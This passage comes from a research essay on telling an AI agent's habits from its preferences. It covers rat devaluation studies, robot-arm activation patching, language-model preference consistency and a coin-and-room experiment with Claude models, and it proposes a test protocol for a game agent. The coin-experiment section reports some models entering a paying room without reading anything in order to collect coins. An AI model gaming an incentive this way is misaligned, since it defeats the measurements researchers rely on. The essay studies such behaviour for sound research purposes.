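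Two details make this result convincing. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't discover then that pressing led to a food they now disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control rats had also been ill and had also learned to dislike a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

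A rat pressing purely from habit would have kept pressing after the food was devalued. Rats tend to react more to devaluation when pressing faster had reliably earned them more food. By analogy, a game agent trained on rewards might react more than one trained only to copy players, though that is a guess.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests two ways to devalue an outcome for a machine. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first requires an agent that is still learning. A finished game agent has fixed weights and receives no reward while it plays, so an experimenter would have to change the game, for example by making berries poisonous, and let the agent see the effect. An agent that remembers only the last few seconds would soon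 forget what it saw. Telling the agent works only if it understands the warning, which seems more likely for SIMA 2 than for SIMA 1.

If the agent switches to mushrooms after hearing that the berries are poisonous, its choice depends on what the food is for, so it isn't acting purely from habit. But an agent with no preferences would also switch if it understood the command, because poisonous berries no longer satisfy "get some food". If the agent keeps picking berries, it could be acting from habit, it could have ignored the warning, or it could value having berries whether or not anybody can eat them.

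Starting the agent with a bag full of berries is a milder change that avoids part of this problem. The berries on the bush still count as food, but most players would value another handful less. If the agent then picks fewer berries, it is taking some account of what it already has, unless it is copying players who did the same.

### Moving the object

Another way to tell whether an agent is acting from habit or pursuing an outcome is to keep the outcome the same and disrupt the usual way of reaching it. Grant and colleagues did this with a real robot arm running π0.5. When they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It closed its gripper on air, or on another block if one was there, and then let go.

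The arm did this while the researchers were overwriting two late layers of its network with activations recorded during a different task. Without this interference, the same policy went to the object's new position, so the result doesn't show that the policy habitually ignores where things are. It suggests that those late layers hold something like "move to this place" rather than "get that object".

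The same interference worked less well on other networks. In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, excluding near-ties. Grant and colleagues also found that a different edit, at the network positions that hold the instruction, could restore the right goal in four of the five policies when the prompt was empty. Choosing a goal and moving towards it seem to be partly separate in those networks, so it is reasonable to ask about an agent's tendency to choose berries separately from its skill at reaching them.

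Ordinary policies have trouble with moved objects. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO results in which, after small changes in object position, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. A policy this brittle would probably fail any test that blocks the usual route, whatever it preferred.

### Consistent choices in words

Language models can be given far more choices than a robot arm can. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and used the answers to estimate a score for each outcome, with a margin of uncertainty.

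They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to the kayak. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the scores also changed little with the language of the question, its phrasing or the labels on the options.

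Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. That conclusion is too strong for the question here, because a fixed list of priors would predict the same consistent choices, as it would for Brown and Young's maze agents. Larger models also had more similar scores, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to shared training text. The models may have picked up these tendencies largely from what people write.

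The models also only stated what they would prefer. When they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the offer was $10,000 and always took the car when the offer was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and their scores fit the data better when they average over both orders. A game agent that always walked to the left would likewise look indifferent between berries and mushrooms after averaging. But a habit of going left is also a default, so researchers should report the results for each side as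 well as the average.

### Choosing when it costs something

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had models act on their choices. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to read and answer. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The model toured all four rooms before it could choose between them.

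In some sessions, the model started with 200 coins and, after four letters, had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room or 2 to enter the criticism room. In other sessions, it instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table gives the share of letters that came from the favourite room, where an even split would be 25%.

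| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 favoured the room throughout, though less strongly once coins were involved. Sonnet 4 clearly favoured it at first, but this preference nearly disappeared. Sonnet 3.7 had also named favourite topics when asked but showed no real sign of favouring them in the building, so a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

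The coins had no stated use, so it is hard to accept Tagliabue and Dung's argument that, with a tenfold difference in price, even a share near 25% suggests a strong preference. In the cost sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins, so the price wasn't forcing it to give anything up. Models also paid to enter a room but not to read, so they could pay once and read all 20 letters. When the rooms paid out, some models walked in and out of the criticism room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins this way. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge both problems but think the differences between models show that the letters still mattered.

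Researchers gave language models a questionnaire about well-being, and trivial changes to the prompt shifted the answers. Asking Opus 4 to reply in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294. Anyone who rewords a command to test an agent's defaults should expect its behavior to shift somewhat, even when the meaning stays the same.

In a game, the distance, time or health an agent gives up to get something is a better measure of how much it wants that thing than the coins it spends. But this only works if the agent avoids such losses in other situations. If the agent wanders through thorns when there is no food nearby, its willingness to cross thorns for berries is not evidence that it wants the berries.

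### Costs that no player faced

Behavioural cloning creates another difficulty, because the players also had to weigh food against effort. Perhaps they walked up to 30 metres further for berries than for mushrooms, and took the mushrooms when the berries were further away than that. A good clone will do the same, so it will appear to have a preference of its own.

The distances in the test therefore have to lie outside the range in the recordings. But an agent may then keep walking for 60 metres because it has never seen anyone turn back. A separate set of runs with a longer route to the mushrooms helps to check for this. The table shows three invented agents that behave identically when both foods are equally close.

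| How the agent chooses | Equally close | Berries 60 m further | Mushrooms 60 m further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on a food, then goes to it however far it is | 85% berries | 85% | 85% |
| Takes the nearer food, and usually berries in a tie | 85% berries | 0% | 100% |
| Weighs the food against the distance | 85% berries | 60% | 96% |

The first agent behaves as expected from a fixed prior over goals combined with good navigation. It pursues berries in 85% of runs and mushrooms in the other 15%, with equal persistence. The second agent has a habit that affects its choice only when nothing else favors one option. The third behaves as though berries were worth walking a limited extra distance.

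The odds that the agent chooses berries fall from 0.85/0.15 to 0.60/0.40 when the berries are 60 metres further away. The log-odds fall from 1.73 to 0.41, or by 0.022 per metre. If they keep falling at that rate, the agent will choose each food half the time when the berries are about 78 metres further away.

Adding a second deterrent makes the test stronger. Suppose losing 10 health points on the way to the berries also lowers the agent's rate of choosing them to 60%. Losing 10 health points therefore deters this agent about as much as walking 60 metres. If the same ratio holds when the deterrents are on the way to the mushrooms, one value for each food and one weight for each deterrent explain all of the agent's choices. A prior could match those choices only if it varied with distance and health loss.

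### A protocol for "get some food"

These tests work best when used together on an agent that picks berries over equally close mushrooms about 85% of the time. With 200 runs per condition, the sampling error on that figure is about five percentage points either way.

Researchers should first check that the agent can do what the later tests require. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts this way because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. Researchers should present each food by itself and ask the agent for it by name. They should also check that the agent has the unusual skills the tests require, such as opening a gate or knocking an object off a ledge.

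Next, testers *balance the positions*. They mirror each clearing and swap the two foods, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. If the agent picks berries in 97% of runs when the berries are on the left and 73% when they are on the right, the average is still 85%, but the agent's default is partly a habit of going left.

They then *reword the command*, using phrases like "find something to eat" and "I'm hungry" that fit both foods. If the agent still functions without words, a blank command shows how much of its default choice comes from the scene. Next, they *name each food* in a command while both are in view.

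To *lengthen one route*, testers place one food further away than in any recording, then do the same with the other. To *block the usual method*, they can put the berries on a ledge, so that the agent has to knock them down with a stone, and leave the mushrooms within reach. The recordings should contain stone-throwing, but never at food. The testers then swap the berries and mushrooms. They also put a clay pot on the ledge to check whether the agent throws stones at anything there.

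Finally, they *make one food useless* by telling the agent that the berries are poisonous or letting it see them harm another character. In other runs, the mushrooms are poisonous instead. As with the control rats, they should also do runs where the warning is about something irrelevant, such as the firewood, because any warning might disrupt the agent.

| Test | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
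| Balance positions | The choice follows the side or the spot | A habit tied to place |
| Reword | One phrase shifts the choice a lot, although both foods still fit | A learned link between a phrase and a food |
| Name the mushrooms | Berries as often as with a blank command | Inattention to the words |
| Name the mushrooms | Mushrooms nearly every time | A default that gives way to the user, of any origin |
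| Lengthen one route | The share of berries stays the same whichever route is longer | A fixed prior over goals |
| Lengthen one route | The share falls gradually, at a rate that other costs confirm | A preference |
| Block the usual method | The agent stands under the ledge pressing the pick-up key | A habit |
| Block the usual method | It takes the mushrooms | A flexible prior or a weak preference |
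| Block the usual method | It knocks down berries but not pots | Pursuit of berries as an outcome |
| Make berries useless | It switches to mushrooms | A choice that depends on what the food is for |
| Make berries useless | It keeps picking berries | A habit, a missed warning, or a value placed on berries themselves |

No single row is enough to establish a preference. Knocking down the berries comes close, but an agent would also do that if it chose berries by a fixed prior and then pursued them cleverly. The evidence is strong if the same agent also walks farther for berries than for mushrooms, gives up on berries when they take too much effort to reach, and makes similar trade-offs in unfamiliar clearings. An agent that passes the ledge test but chooses berries 85% of the time at every distance has a goal when it acts, but shows no sign of caring which goal it gets.

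The whole protocol has perhaps 20 conditions, or 4,000 runs. At half a minute each, that is about 33 hours of play, which researchers can divide among many copies of the game. It would take very little compute compared with training another agent.
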